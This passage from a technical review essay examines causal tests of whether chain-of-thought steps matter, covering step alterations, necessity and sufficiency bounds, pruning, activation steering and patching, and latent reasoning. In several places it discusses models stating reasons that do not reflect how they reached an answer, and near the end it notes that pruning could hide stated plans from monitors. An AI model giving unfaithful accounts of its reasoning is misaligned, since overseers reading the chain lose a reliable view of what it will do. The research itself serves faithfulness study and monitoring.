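In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause climate change, but the agent still gave essentially its original answer. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to what it would have said without the change. He concludes that the reasoning is a kind of theater, and calls this behavior good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness.

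The violation rates call for caution because the paper mentions 500 queries in one place and 30 audited traces in another. Thirty traces could not produce all three rates, since a rate that rounds to 96 percent takes at least 23 traces, 92 percent takes 12 and 20 percent takes 5, for a total of 40. The audits also changed only the first step, which leaves the agent the most later steps in which to recover. Khanzadeh found that longer chains on general-knowledge questions went with more similar answers, as expected if each additional step is another chance to correct the error.

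The conclusion about theater also goes beyond what a total effect can show. If the agent corrects a false premise in its second step and then answers from the correction, the first step has no total effect, but the rest of the reasoning may have strongly affected the answer. The agent even had to take the false premise into account to reject it. The experiment shows only that the answer doesn't depend on getting the first step right.

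This also answers the general objection. Repair is one way the model responds to a changed step, so it belongs in the total effect. In the pens example, the total effect of 0.39 includes the model's repairs and correctly describes how much the answer depends on step 1 for a model that checks its work. Dropping the repaired runs would raise the effect to 0.99, but only because the remaining runs are, by construction, the ones that ended in a wrong answer.

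To tell whether the model ignored an altered step or repaired it, one has to read the continuations. Jia and Mu sorted them into three groups: those that reached the correct answer without comment, those that openly corrected the error, and those that carried it through to a wrong answer. They also counted how many of the tokens found only in the altered step reappeared later. Continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of these tokens than those that reached the correct answer without comment. This is good evidence that the wrong answers came from the inserted content rather than chance.

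Holding the later text fixed prevents the model from writing a correction, but the model can still use other steps to get around the error, as in the experiments in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. To learn what would happen if the model couldn't repair the error at all, a researcher also has to intervene on the repairs, either by rerunning the model each time one appears, as in the resilience procedure, or by altering every other step that contains the same information.

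## Necessary and sufficient steps, and removing the rest

Long reasoning chains take a lot of compute to generate, so researchers want to delete the steps that aren't needed to reach the answer. One way to choose them comes from Pearl's work on whether a particular cause was necessary for an effect, sufficient for it, or both.

### Three probabilities about individual runs

Let X be 1 if a run contains the original step and 0 if it contains an altered one, and let Y be 1 if the run ends in the tracked answer. Y(1) and Y(0) are the potential outcomes of the same run. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, define three quantities:

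PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

PNS = P(Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0)

Among runs that had the original step and reached the answer, the *probability of necessity* (PN) is the share that would have missed it with the altered step. Among runs that had the altered step and missed the answer, the *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the share that would have reached it with the original step. The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the share of all runs that would reach the answer with the original step and miss it with the altered one.

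Tian and Pearl explain that the probability of sufficiency (PS) reflects whether a cause can produce the effect, while the probability of necessity (PN) reflects whether anything else could have produced it. A reasoning step that checks an earlier result by repeating it can therefore be sufficient for the answer without being necessary.

All three probabilities depend on both potential outcomes of the same run, so an ATE alone doesn't determine them. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give the example of a trial in which 10 percent of patients die with a drug and 10 percent die without it. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save 10 percent of patients and kill another 10 percent. The ATE is zero in both cases, because

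ATE = PNS − P(Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1)

The first term is the probability of benefit and the second is the probability of harm. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) criticizes the use of these two probabilities in treatment decisions. Since nobody can observe an individual effect, even extensive data on other patients can't fully determine the probabilities. But an experiment can put bounds on them, sometimes very tight ones.

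### What an experiment can establish

Let p₁ be the probability of the answer with the original step and p₀ the probability with the altered one. Tian and Pearl show that these two numbers give the bounds

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The lower bound holds because the probability of harm can't be negative, so the probability of benefit is at least the ATE. The upper bound holds because a run can benefit only if it reaches the answer with the original step, which has probability p₁, and misses it with the altered one, which has probability 1 − p₀.

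In the juggler example, p₁ was 0.80 and p₀ was 0.60, so the PNS is between 0.20 and 0.40. For step 1 of the pens example, where the model regenerates the later steps, p₁ was 0.99 and p₀ was 0.60, so the PNS is between 0.39 and 0.40. When p₁ is at least p₀, the width of the range is the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. The range is therefore narrow whenever the original step nearly always leads to the answer.

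For runs from a saved prefix, PN is PNS divided by p₁, and PS is PNS divided by 1 − p₀. For step 1, PN is about 0.39 to 0.40 and PS is at least 0.975. So if a run with the correct product ended at 17, there is roughly a 40 percent chance that the error would have led to a different answer. If a run with the error ended at a different answer, the correct product would almost certainly have led to 17.

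These quantities differ from the two similarly named tests in the True-Thinking Score (TTS). With steps 1 and 2 correct, the model's early-exit answer was 17 with probability 0.98 after the intact check and 0.95 after the altered one. The check's PN is therefore only 0.03 to 0.05, but its PS is at least 0.03/0.05 = 0.60. Pearl's PS leaves the context intact and considers only the few runs that failed, whereas the TTS "sufficiency" test alters the context and considers all runs.

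In medicine, data on patients who chose their own treatment can narrow the bounds further. Mueller and Pearl describe an imaginary drug that raises survival from 21 to 49 percent in randomized trials, for both men and women. When they add data on people who chose whether to take it, the bounds shrink to single values. Women have a 28 percent chance of benefit and no risk of harm, while men have a 49 percent chance of benefit and a 21 percent risk of harm. The extra information comes from confounding, since people's choices were related to how they would respond to the drug. Runs from a fixed prefix have no confounding of this kind, so logs of the model's natural behavior can't narrow the bounds for a reasoning step.

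Knowing more about the mechanism can also narrow the range of possible values for the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). In *Causes of Effects* (2021), experimental data on a coin bet allow any PNS from 0 to 0.5 for betting on heads. But betting on heads helps exactly when the coin lands heads, so the PNS is 1 for those flips, 0 for the others and 0.5 overall. A language model's random draws could be used in the same way as the coin flips, but only under an untestable rule for matching draws between runs, such as the Gumbel-max method.

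A common way to get a single number is to assume *monotonicity*, which here means that the altered step never leads to the answer in a run where the original would have failed. The probability of harm is then zero and PNS equals the ATE, which is 0.39 for step 1. The assumption can be false for reasoning steps, because an obvious error might prompt the model to check its work and find a different mistake.

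Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, also consider monotonicity a poor fit for mechanisms that are truly random. In their framework, if nothing hidden affects the outcome, the two potential outcomes are independent and

PNS = p₁ × (1 − p₀)

For step 1 this is 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.396. The probability of harm is 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, so monotonicity fails slightly. It would hold only if p₁ were 1 or p₀ were 0. The choice of assumption makes little difference for step 1, but in the juggler example monotonicity gives 0.20 and independence gives 0.32.

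### From probabilities to shorter chains

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to reasoning chains in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They define a whole chain's sufficiency as the probability that inserting it would turn a wrong answer into a correct one. For a single step in a chain that led to the correct answer, they define necessity as the probability that the answer would have been wrong if that step had been corrupted and the model had then rewritten the later steps. A step's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the original chain gives the correct answer and the altered chain doesn't.

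They then prove that if the original chain always gives the correct answer y,

PNS = 1 − P(y | do(altered chain))

This follows from the definition. If the original chain succeeds in every run, a run benefits from the step exactly when the altered chain fails. The bounds give the same result because both equal 1 − p₀ when p₁ is 1, so the lemma holds without assuming monotonicity.

The pruning algorithm works as follows:

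1. Check whether the chain leads to the correct answer, and stop if it doesn't.
2. Take the steps in order. Replace each with an alternative that has a different meaning, and have a model continue from there several times.
3. Have a validation model score the altered chains, for logical coherence as well as for the final answer. The step's estimated PNS is 1 minus the mean score.
4. Keep the step if its PNS is above a threshold, and otherwise drop it.

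This comparison uses a complete original chain but an altered chain that the model still has to finish, a mismatch much like the one in Mahale's example of the useless coin flip. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in half of its attempts, and a successful chain begins with "Let me read the question carefully." If the researcher replaces this with an equally empty remark, the model still succeeds half the time. The original remark therefore gets an estimated PNS of 0.5 even though it has no total effect.

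On an easy problem, however, the model may simply redo the sum if a researcher alters "12 + 5 = 17", so the step gets a PNS near zero. This score shows that the model can redo the work when it has room to write, but it doesn't show that the model can answer correctly without that work. In the early-exit test, the model answered 17 only 40 percent of the time after step 1 alone.

These are Yu and colleagues' results when Qwen2.5-72B both wrote the chains and continued the altered ones:

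| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 113.8 | 26.6 | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 109.2 | 90.4 | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| MATH-500 | 281.8 | 169.4 | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| AIME | 531.3 | 522.7 | 16.7% | 23.3% |

Pruning removed 77 percent of the tokens on GSM8K but less than 2 percent on AIME. AIME chains may contain less redundancy, but the mismatch in the comparison would produce the same pattern. If most continuations fail whatever the researcher changes, nearly every step looks necessary.

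The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because the algorithm takes the correct answer as an input. That answer isn't available when a model answers a new question, so the table doesn't show that pruning makes a model more accurate. Deleting steps from chains that already succeed also can't turn failures into successes, so the rise from 90 to 97 percent must have another source, perhaps new chains that replaced failed ones.

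A fairer test is whether pruned chains help models on questions whose answers they aren't given. Yu and colleagues first put pruned chains into prompts as examples. DeepSeek-V3's responses on GSM8K were 67 percent shorter than with ordinary examples, and its accuracy rose from 97.6 to 99.9 percent. But Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.0 to 81.2 percent. The prompt also told the models to leave out unnecessary steps, so the examples alone may not explain the shorter responses.

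They also fine-tuned three small models on 1,229 chains, once in the original form and once after pruning. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original chains | Pruned chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.4%, 1,442 tokens | 81.6%, 1,457 tokens | 78.2%, 912 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 84.6%, 1,325 tokens | 82.8%, 1,446 tokens | 91.7%, 1,041 tokens |
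| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8%, 1,744 tokens | 59.8%, 2,043 tokens | 86.7%, 1,031 tokens |

Training on pruned chains shortened the responses of all three models. Compared with training on the original chains, it lowered accuracy for the first model and raised it for the other two.

Higher PNS values after pruning are weaker evidence of success, because dropping the lowest-scoring steps raises the average even if nothing else changes. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) used the same kind of intervention on ten questions, and the average PNS rose from 0.41 to 0.88 after pruning. The paper cautiously describes a low PNS as a sign that the model can often recover from the change.

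### Pruning by True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues object that Yu and colleagues test each step only in an unchanged context. They equate the method with ATE(1), the half of the TTS that leaves earlier steps intact. The objection about context is correct, but the two quantities differ because ATE(1) uses early-exit answers, while Yu and colleagues have the model regenerate the later steps.

For pruning, testing in an unchanged context is also reasonable. If the earlier steps are correct and will stay in the chain, it doesn't matter that a check would have been useful after an error. The second context matters more for finding out whether the model can use the check.

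Zhao and colleagues tested pruning on reasoning chains that Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B wrote for MATH problems. They ranked the steps in each chain by TTS, removed some, and gave the model the remaining text. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy. Removing the lowest-scoring half preserved most of it, and removing the lowest-scoring 70 percent lowered it somewhat more. At a similar length, pruning half the steps compared well with asking the model to be concise and with LLMLingua-2, a model trained to delete unimportant tokens.

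This is good evidence that the ranking is useful for compression. However, if a high-scoring sentence like "So the answer is 17" remains after pruning, the model can copy the number. A pruning test is more informative if the researcher also hides such sentences.

Pruning a finished chain saves no computation on the question it came from, since the model has already written the whole chain. Zhao and colleagues therefore used pruned chains for *self-training*, in which a model learns from its own edited output. They removed half the steps from 300 MATH chains and fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on the result. The comparison methods are TokenSkip, which trains on chains shortened by LLMLingua-2, and ST-ICL, which trains on concise chains that the model wrote after seeing concise examples:

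| Method | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| TokenSkip | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| ST-ICL | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Pruning by TTS | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

The paper's text gives the reduction on MATH as 66 percent, but going from 732 to 488 tokens is a cut of one third. The 66 percent is probably the share that remained, since 488/732 is 0.667. On GSM8K the cut was 20 percent.

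A saving of one third with no loss of accuracy on MATH is still useful. But the table has no model trained on the same 300 chains with all their steps, or with a random half of the steps removed. Without those comparisons, it's hard to tell how much of the result depends on choosing steps by TTS. They are especially needed for the 11-point gain on GSM8K, because it isn't obvious why deleting steps from MATH chains would make a model better at school-level problems.

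### Changing the model instead of the text

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* takes a different approach to finding removable steps, arguing that editing the text can hide a step's importance whether the model rewrites the later steps or the researcher keeps them.

*Interventional Step Credit* (ISC) therefore leaves the text alone and changes the model's weights. The procedure for one step is:

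1. Cut the chain off just before the step and have the original model answer immediately.
2. Make a copy of the model and train it briefly to be less likely to write that step after that prefix. A penalty discourages changes in what the copy predicts for other chains.
3. Give both models the same prefix and compare the average log probability per token that they assign to the answer from stage 1. The absolute difference is the step's credit.

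In the pens example, step 2 is "12 + 5 = 17". Given only step 1, the original model answers 17 with probability 0.40. If unlearning step 2 lowers that probability to 0.10, and 17 is a single token, the credit for step 2 is |ln 0.40 − ln 0.10| = 1.39. The idea is that the model is already preparing the addition after step 1, and that its immediate answer relies on the same computation.

ISC measures whether weakening the model's tendency to write a step also changes its answer. Neither model receives the text of the step as input, so ISC doesn't measure whether the model uses the step once it is written. In the example, the prefix before the final check already contains "12 + 5 = 17", so unlearning the check might lower the probability of 17 only from 0.97 to 0.96, a credit of 0.01. ISC, like ATE(1), therefore tends to give little credit to checks of correct results.

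Changing the weights, unlike editing the text, can violate modularity because the same weights compute every step and the answer. Unlearning one addition could damage the model's ability to add in general. The researchers checked for this by testing the altered models on 25 unrelated problems. Accuracy was similar whether the unlearned step had high or low credit, so general damage doesn't seem to explain why unlearning high-credit steps had larger effects on the answer.

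The paper also tests pruning on 50 correct chains from a 7-billion-parameter model, always hiding the step that contains the final answer. Pruning by ISC generally preserved accuracy better than pruning by the attention a step receives or by how uncertain the model was while writing it. The advantage was largest when most of the steps had been removed.

The credit is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where the reward favors correct answers and, among those, shorter chains. Ordinarily, training reinforces or penalizes every step in a chain equally. The method, called IGPO, changes this for correct chains. If a correct chain scored higher than the model's other attempts, IGPO reinforces its low-credit steps at only 50 or 70 percent of the usual strength, depending on the model. If the chain scored lower, usually because it was too long, IGPO does not penalize its high-credit steps.

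Unlearning every step during training would be too expensive. The researchers instead measured credit on 1,000 correct chains per model, labeled the top 40 percent of steps as important, and trained a separate model to predict the labels. These are the average results on six math benchmarks, alongside an earlier method that uses the same kind of reward without step credit:

| | 1.5B model | 7B model |
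| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 54.5%, 7,754 tokens | 69.4%, 6,557 tokens |
| Earlier method without step credit | 62.2%, 4,046 tokens | 73.7%, 4,233 tokens |
| IGPO | 62.9%, 3,319 tokens | 73.9%, 2,491 tokens |

IGPO shortened the 7B model's responses by 62 percent. Nearly all of the accuracy gain also appears without step credit, so step credit seems mainly to shorten responses. The size of this effect is uncertain because the two methods may also differ in other settings.

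A more controlled test on the 1.5B model replaced unlearning with text perturbations like Zhao and colleagues' and left the rest of the training unchanged. Accuracy was similar, but unlearning produced shorter responses and scored 0.90 on a combined measure of accuracy and length, compared with 0.80 for the perturbations. At equal accuracy, that difference corresponds to a tenth of the original response length. This is a modest improvement, given that unlearning requires fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for every step it labels.

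### Why a removable step may still have been used

These pruning results don't show that the model ignored the removed steps. If step 2 and the check both contain the 17, step 2 can be removed without changing the answer, even if the model took its answer from step 2 in the original run. In Tian and Pearl's terms, step 2 has a low PN because another process could have produced the same answer.

A step may also have influenced later steps before the researcher removes it. In Bogdan and colleagues' example, the model's decision to convert a base-16 number to decimal sharply raised the chance of a correct answer. Deleting that sentence from the finished chain would leave the decimal number and the calculation that followed, so the model could still answer correctly, even though it might never have written them without the decision.

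Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing earlier work on compression, that a pruned step may still have contributed causally. In their own results, nearly 30 percent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps on MATH were decorative by their threshold of 0.005, yet they could remove 50 percent of the steps and keep most of the accuracy. At least a fifth of all steps were therefore removable despite having a measurable effect.

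Self-training complicates this further because it changes the model. If the new model solves a problem without writing a certain step, it may have learned to do that step internally, so its success is weak evidence about whether the old model needed to write the step out.

Pruning could also make chains less useful for catching unsafe plans. If the model would take the same action without the sentence that states its plan, pruning could remove the clearest statement of what the model was going to do.

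## What a step's effect says about the model's internal computation

A sentence that states a plan can be informative even if removing it changes nothing. Three claims about a step are easy to confuse here:

1. The text of the step affects the answer.
2. The model computes with the step's content, for example by adding 5 to the 12 it contains.
3. The step truthfully describes how the model reaches the answer.

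Experiments that edit the text test only the first claim directly. Zhao and colleagues go further when they write that models "often verbalize reasoning steps without actually performing them internally".

### Why an effect on the answer doesn't settle the rest

A step can affect the answer without the model using its content. A false equation such as "3 × 4 = 14" may make the model rely less on the whole chain, which would lower the probability of 17 even if the model never adds anything to 14.

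A step can also score low even when the model did some computation to produce it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples of low-scoring steps, a model checks the area of a quadrilateral by splitting it into two triangles. It gets 4.5 for the second triangle, adds 1.5 for the first, and notes that the total of 6 is the same as before. The network must have produced the 4.5 and the 6 somehow, so it's misleading to say that it didn't perform the step. The low score means that the step's text made almost no difference to the answer, which the model could reach in other ways.

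The third claim can be false when the first two are true. Suppose a model chooses option B because of a hint in the question, but writes "Option B is the cheapest, so it fits best" before answering. If changing B to C in that sentence changes the answer, the text has an effect and the model used its content, but the sentence still gives the wrong reason for choosing B. A step can also be truthful and have no effect. A model might work out 3 × 4 while reading the question, write the result down, and then answer from the earlier computation instead of the text.

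The third claim is closest to what faithfulness usually means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) adds that a chain can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a few sentences can't describe everything a network computes. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between how information flows through the network and how the text gradually expresses it. Testing the second and third claims therefore requires looking inside the network.

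### Steering a model to use a step or ignore it

A language model's network processes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has a vector of typically a few thousand numbers, its *activations*, which later computation builds on. Zhao and colleagues looked for a pattern in these vectors that controls whether the model uses a step. They took steps with a True-Thinking Score of at least 0.9 and steps with a score of zero, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted:

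v = mean activations of high-scoring steps − mean activations of zero-scoring steps

They call v the *TrueThinking direction*. They steer the model by adding v to the activations of a step's tokens at one layer, or subtracting it, without changing the text.

The *engagement test* uses cases where the model answers correctly even though one step contains an altered number. Adding v should make the model follow the altered step, so a change from right to wrong counts as a success. The *disengagement test* uses cases where the altered step led the model to a wrong answer. Subtracting v should make the model ignore the step, so a change from wrong to right counts as a success.

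This table gives the percentage of answers that changed in the expected way. The random vectors have the same length as v. Qwen is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Llama is a similar model with 8 billion parameters, and Nemotron has 1.5 billion parameters. AMC is a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions.

| Dataset and model | Engagement, v | Engagement, random | Disengagement, v | Disengagement, random |
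| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMC, Qwen | 55.0 | 4.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 |
| AMC, Llama | 17.6 | 3.5 | 35.3 | 20.6 |
| AMC, Nemotron | 35.7 | 4.5 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| MATH, Qwen | 49.8 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 30.2 |
| MATH, Llama | 14.0 | 5.0 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| MATH, Nemotron | 59.5 | 21.5 | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| AIME, Qwen | 55.5 | 1.5 | 53.6 | 21.4 |
| AIME, Llama | 38.0 | 2.5 | 47.1 | 29.4 |
| AIME, Nemotron | 39.0 | 6.5 | 91.2 | 76.5 |

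The direction outperforms the random vectors in every row, by 35 points on average in the engagement test and 19 in the disengagement test. Zhao and colleagues extracted it from AMC problems only, so its success on the other datasets does not come from memorizing examples. It also had an effect on everyday-knowledge questions.

The direction's effect also depends on how the steps are chosen. Ranking steps by how much deleting them changed the early-exit answer produced a direction that changed at most 11 percent of answers in the engagement test. This fits the earlier comparison on MATH, in which the full score gave a much stronger direction than ATE(1) alone.

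Random vectors do surprisingly well in the disengagement test, probably because the error sits in an otherwise correct chain. Any disturbance that obscures the altered number could let the rest of the chain determine the answer. Nemotron's rate of 91.2 percent on AIME is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. The percentages for that model and dataset are consistent with a sample of 34, which would make the comparison 31 answers against 26.

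Each figure also comes from whichever layer worked best, which inflates it. Suppose a vector has a 50 percent chance of changing each of 34 answers at any of 28 layers. If the layers' results were independent, the best layer would change about 67 percent of the answers on average. The real inflation is smaller because neighboring layers give similar results, and the random vectors' figures are inflated in the same way. But the absolute rates are still too high. Choosing the layer on one set of problems and testing it on another would fix this.

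*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a somewhat stricter control in a similar experiment, which pushes a model's yes-or-no answer along a chosen direction. The control vectors are random, have the same length, and are at right angles to that direction. With thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles anyway, so the main benefit would come from drawing many of them to show how much the rates vary by chance.

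The most serious problem is that the direction is defined using steps selected by their score. This isn't completely circular, since the steering could have failed on new steps and problems. But steps that score at least 0.9 are very rare, and many are probably sentences like "So the answer is 17". The direction might then represent "this is the final result" rather than "use this step". If so, adding it to an altered step would make the model copy a wrong number, which would also count as a success in the engagement test. A researcher could rule this out by extracting the direction again without steps that state the answer.

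Steering along v raised attention to the step's tokens by 193 percent on average, and steering against it lowered attention by 32 percent. But increased attention can't fully explain the effect of steering. When Zhao and colleagues directly multiplied the attention to a step by 100, the effect in the engagement test was usually much smaller than that of steering, although it was larger for Llama on AMC (24.8 against 17.6 percent).

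They also steered the decorative self-checks that had failed to correct errors in the earlier steps. Adding v to the checks' tokens corrected about 51 percent of the wrong answers at the best layer. So the text of these checks contained information that the model could use after a small change to its activations. That supports the reading that the model had been ignoring the checks, at least in a context full of errors.

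Zhao and colleagues call the direction an existence proof, which seems right, because it shows that something in the activations affects how much a model relies on a step. It does not show that the score correctly identifies this reliance for an individual step.

### Patching a step so that a known answer should follow

A change from a right answer to a wrong one could mean that the model followed the altered step or just that the steering disrupted its reasoning. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) avoid this ambiguity by predicting the exact wrong answer in advance.

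Their problems are chains of made-up facts. In an example of the same kind, the mentor of Dax is Wug, the neighbor of Wug is Blick, and the neighbor of Fep is Zorp. The model has to name the neighbor of Dax's mentor. It writes "Step 1: Wug", then "Step 2: Blick", and answers Blick. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Change one fact in the prompt, so that the mentor of Dax is Fep, and let the model write its steps again.
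2. Save the activations at the tokens where it writes "Fep".
3. Return to the original prompt and chain, and put those activations in place of the ones at "Wug". The text still says "Wug".
4. Let the model continue. If it reads the first step from those activations, it should answer Zorp.

General damage to the computation would rarely produce Zorp, so this is a much better test of whether the model computes with the step's content.

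In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the predicted answer appeared in 76.9 percent of 851 such patches at the eighth of 36 layers. Patching random positions produced it in 11.3 percent of cases. Patching the fact in the prompt, which serves as a practical ceiling, produced it in 83 percent. The paper reports that patching the steps reached about 96 percent of this ceiling, but 76.9 divided by 83 is about 93 percent. The effect was gone by layer 20, presumably because information from the step had already moved to later tokens.

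On the same problems, editing the text from "Wug" to "Fep" produced the predicted answer 88.2 percent of the time. In 111 cases only the text edit worked, and in 14 only the patch did. The gap between the two methods was largest on the easiest problems, at 20 points for two-step chains compared with 7 for six-step chains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model's computation depends on its stated steps.

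However, a patch is a weaker intervention than an edit. When a researcher replaces the activations at layer 8, information about the original word can still reach later tokens through the layers below. The patch also loses information when the two names have different numbers of tokens. Even patching the fact itself failed in 17 percent of cases, although the model clearly needs the fact. The 11-point gap could therefore come partly from steps the model doesn't use and partly from patches that don't fully work.

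The smaller Qwen3-1.7B passed the test less often, at 54.8 percent. Its rate fell from 68 percent on two-step problems to 30 percent on six-step problems, while the 4-billion-parameter model stayed between 75 and 79 percent. The experiment covered only two models from one family, on a task that consists entirely of looking up facts, so it is weak evidence about mathematics or long reasoning chains by current models. Still, the larger model's result shows that a model can compute with most of what it writes.

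### When the intermediate results appear

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached a similar conclusion with small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a value from the model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the chain began predicted A correctly about 18 percent of the time and B about 50 percent. While the model was writing the chain, probes could predict both values almost perfectly, usually a few tokens before the values appeared in the text. Results were similar for eight other models.

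In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing activations in the problem statement with ones from a different problem rarely changed the final answer, while replacing those in the reasoning chain often did. Each result depended mostly on the last place where the chain stated a value the model needed.

This is evidence for all three claims, because the model computed each value at about the time it wrote that value down. But the problems used single digits and the prompt included three worked examples in the same format, so the model was very unlikely to describe any other method in its chain.

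A step's activations can hold information that its text does not. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, took activations from a written chain and inserted them into a run where the model had to answer without reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same setup and notes that activations from a chain with a wrong answer can still lead the model to the correct answer in the second run. So the chain's last sentences may be wrong even though the network had the right information earlier. Editing a step's text also changes the activations at its tokens, so a measured effect may not come from the words alone.

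Finding information in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into parts that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They identified the concepts that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a chain, then removed them and measured how far the answer's probability fell. A large overlap between the concepts active in the two cases hardly predicted a large fall. Some concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written chain, which makes such a chain incomplete but not necessarily false.

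### Does the influence of steps fade along the chain?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report that steps stop mattering after a "reasoning horizon" at 70 to 85 percent of the chain. They alter one step, cut off everything after it, and measure how much the model's preference for the correct answer falls:

NLDD = 100 × (m_clean − m_altered) / |m_clean|

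NLDD stands for normalized logit difference decay. The margin m is the difference between the network's raw scores for the correct answer and for the best wrong one. An NLDD of 100 means the preference for the correct answer has disappeared, and a negative value means it has grown. Ye and colleagues divide both margins by a constant to make different models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the formula.

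They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples each of bracket matching, logic with invented categories, and school-level word problems. The horizon is the step with the highest average NLDD, leaving out the first:

| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word problems | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Bracket matching | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

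Only three of these nine horizons lie between 70 and 85 percent of the chain. On the logic task, Llama and DeepSeek have their horizon at the last step, so there are no later steps over which influence could decay. The table is better evidence that influence peaks late, which agrees with the higher scores Zhao and colleagues found for later steps.

The comparison is also flawed because the clean condition has the complete chain while the altered one stops at the altered step, so NLDD includes the effect of losing all later steps. Suppose the margin in the pens example is 8 with the full chain, 3 if the chain stops after a correct step 1, and 2 if it stops after an altered step 1. NLDD is then 75, but 62.5 of those points come from cutting the chain short. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a low value may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough.

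Their most striking result is Gemma's NLDD of −52.5 on the logic task, where it answered 99 percent of the questions correctly. The negative value means that altering and shortening the chain made Gemma favor the right answer more. This shows that the chain does affect the answer, in an unhelpful direction, because NLDD would be near zero if Gemma ignored it. Ye and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the chain is a justification after the fact.

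They also found a clear case of information that a model didn't use. On the bracket task, probes read the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations with 82 percent accuracy, but Gemma's answers were never correct.

### Reasoning steps without text

Some experimental models pass vectors, called *latent steps*, between stages of reasoning. Nobody can read a latent step, so it can't describe the computation truthfully or falsely. But researchers can change it and measure the effect on the answer.

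*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treated latent steps as variables in a structural causal model. It studied two kinds of latent-reasoning model: Coconut, which feeds its last activations back in as the next input, and CODI, which learns to compress written reasoning into vectors. Each model had six latent steps. The intervention do(hₜ = 0) replaced one step with zeros, and the model then recomputed the later ones.

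Replacing a latent step with a vector of zeros changed the answer to school-level word problems in about 10 to 20 percent of cases or more for several models. On everyday-knowledge questions, the figure was mostly below 10 percent. Some steps, often those in the middle, affected the answer much more than others. But a model would hardly ever produce a vector of zeros itself, which makes this the latent equivalent of an off-policy edit. The changed answers may therefore partly reflect disruption from an unfamiliar input.

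They also measured how changing one step affected the model's predictions at later steps. In written chains, each step usually influenced the next one most. With latent steps, the influence more often skipped over intermediate steps, sometimes going from an early step straight to the last.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) replaces latent steps with steps from another problem. As in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's test, the replacement should lead to a particular answer. The two problems had the same final input but different intermediate results. Swapping the activations at the start of latent reasoning produced the other problem's answer in 90.1 percent of cases. The rate was 80.1 percent for swaps at the first latent step, 71.5 percent at the second and 0.5 percent at the fifth. The later steps may still do something, but the intermediate result no longer reaches the answer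 through them. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also found that removing the earliest latent vectors did the most damage.

Even with latent steps, researchers can easily mistake a pattern for a mechanism. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compares Coconut with a control model that has the same number of "thought" positions and similar training but doesn't feed its activations back in. If the control shows the same patterns, they can't be evidence that the model reasons through this feedback. *SCIT* (2026) examines which stored part of the network's state carries a latent step's effect, since the vector a researcher can decode may not be the one that later computation uses.

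### What a near-zero effect means for monitoring

People who read chains of thought to catch misbehavior want to know whether the text reveals what a model will do. A step's near-zero effect on the answer can be interpreted sceptically or more favorably.

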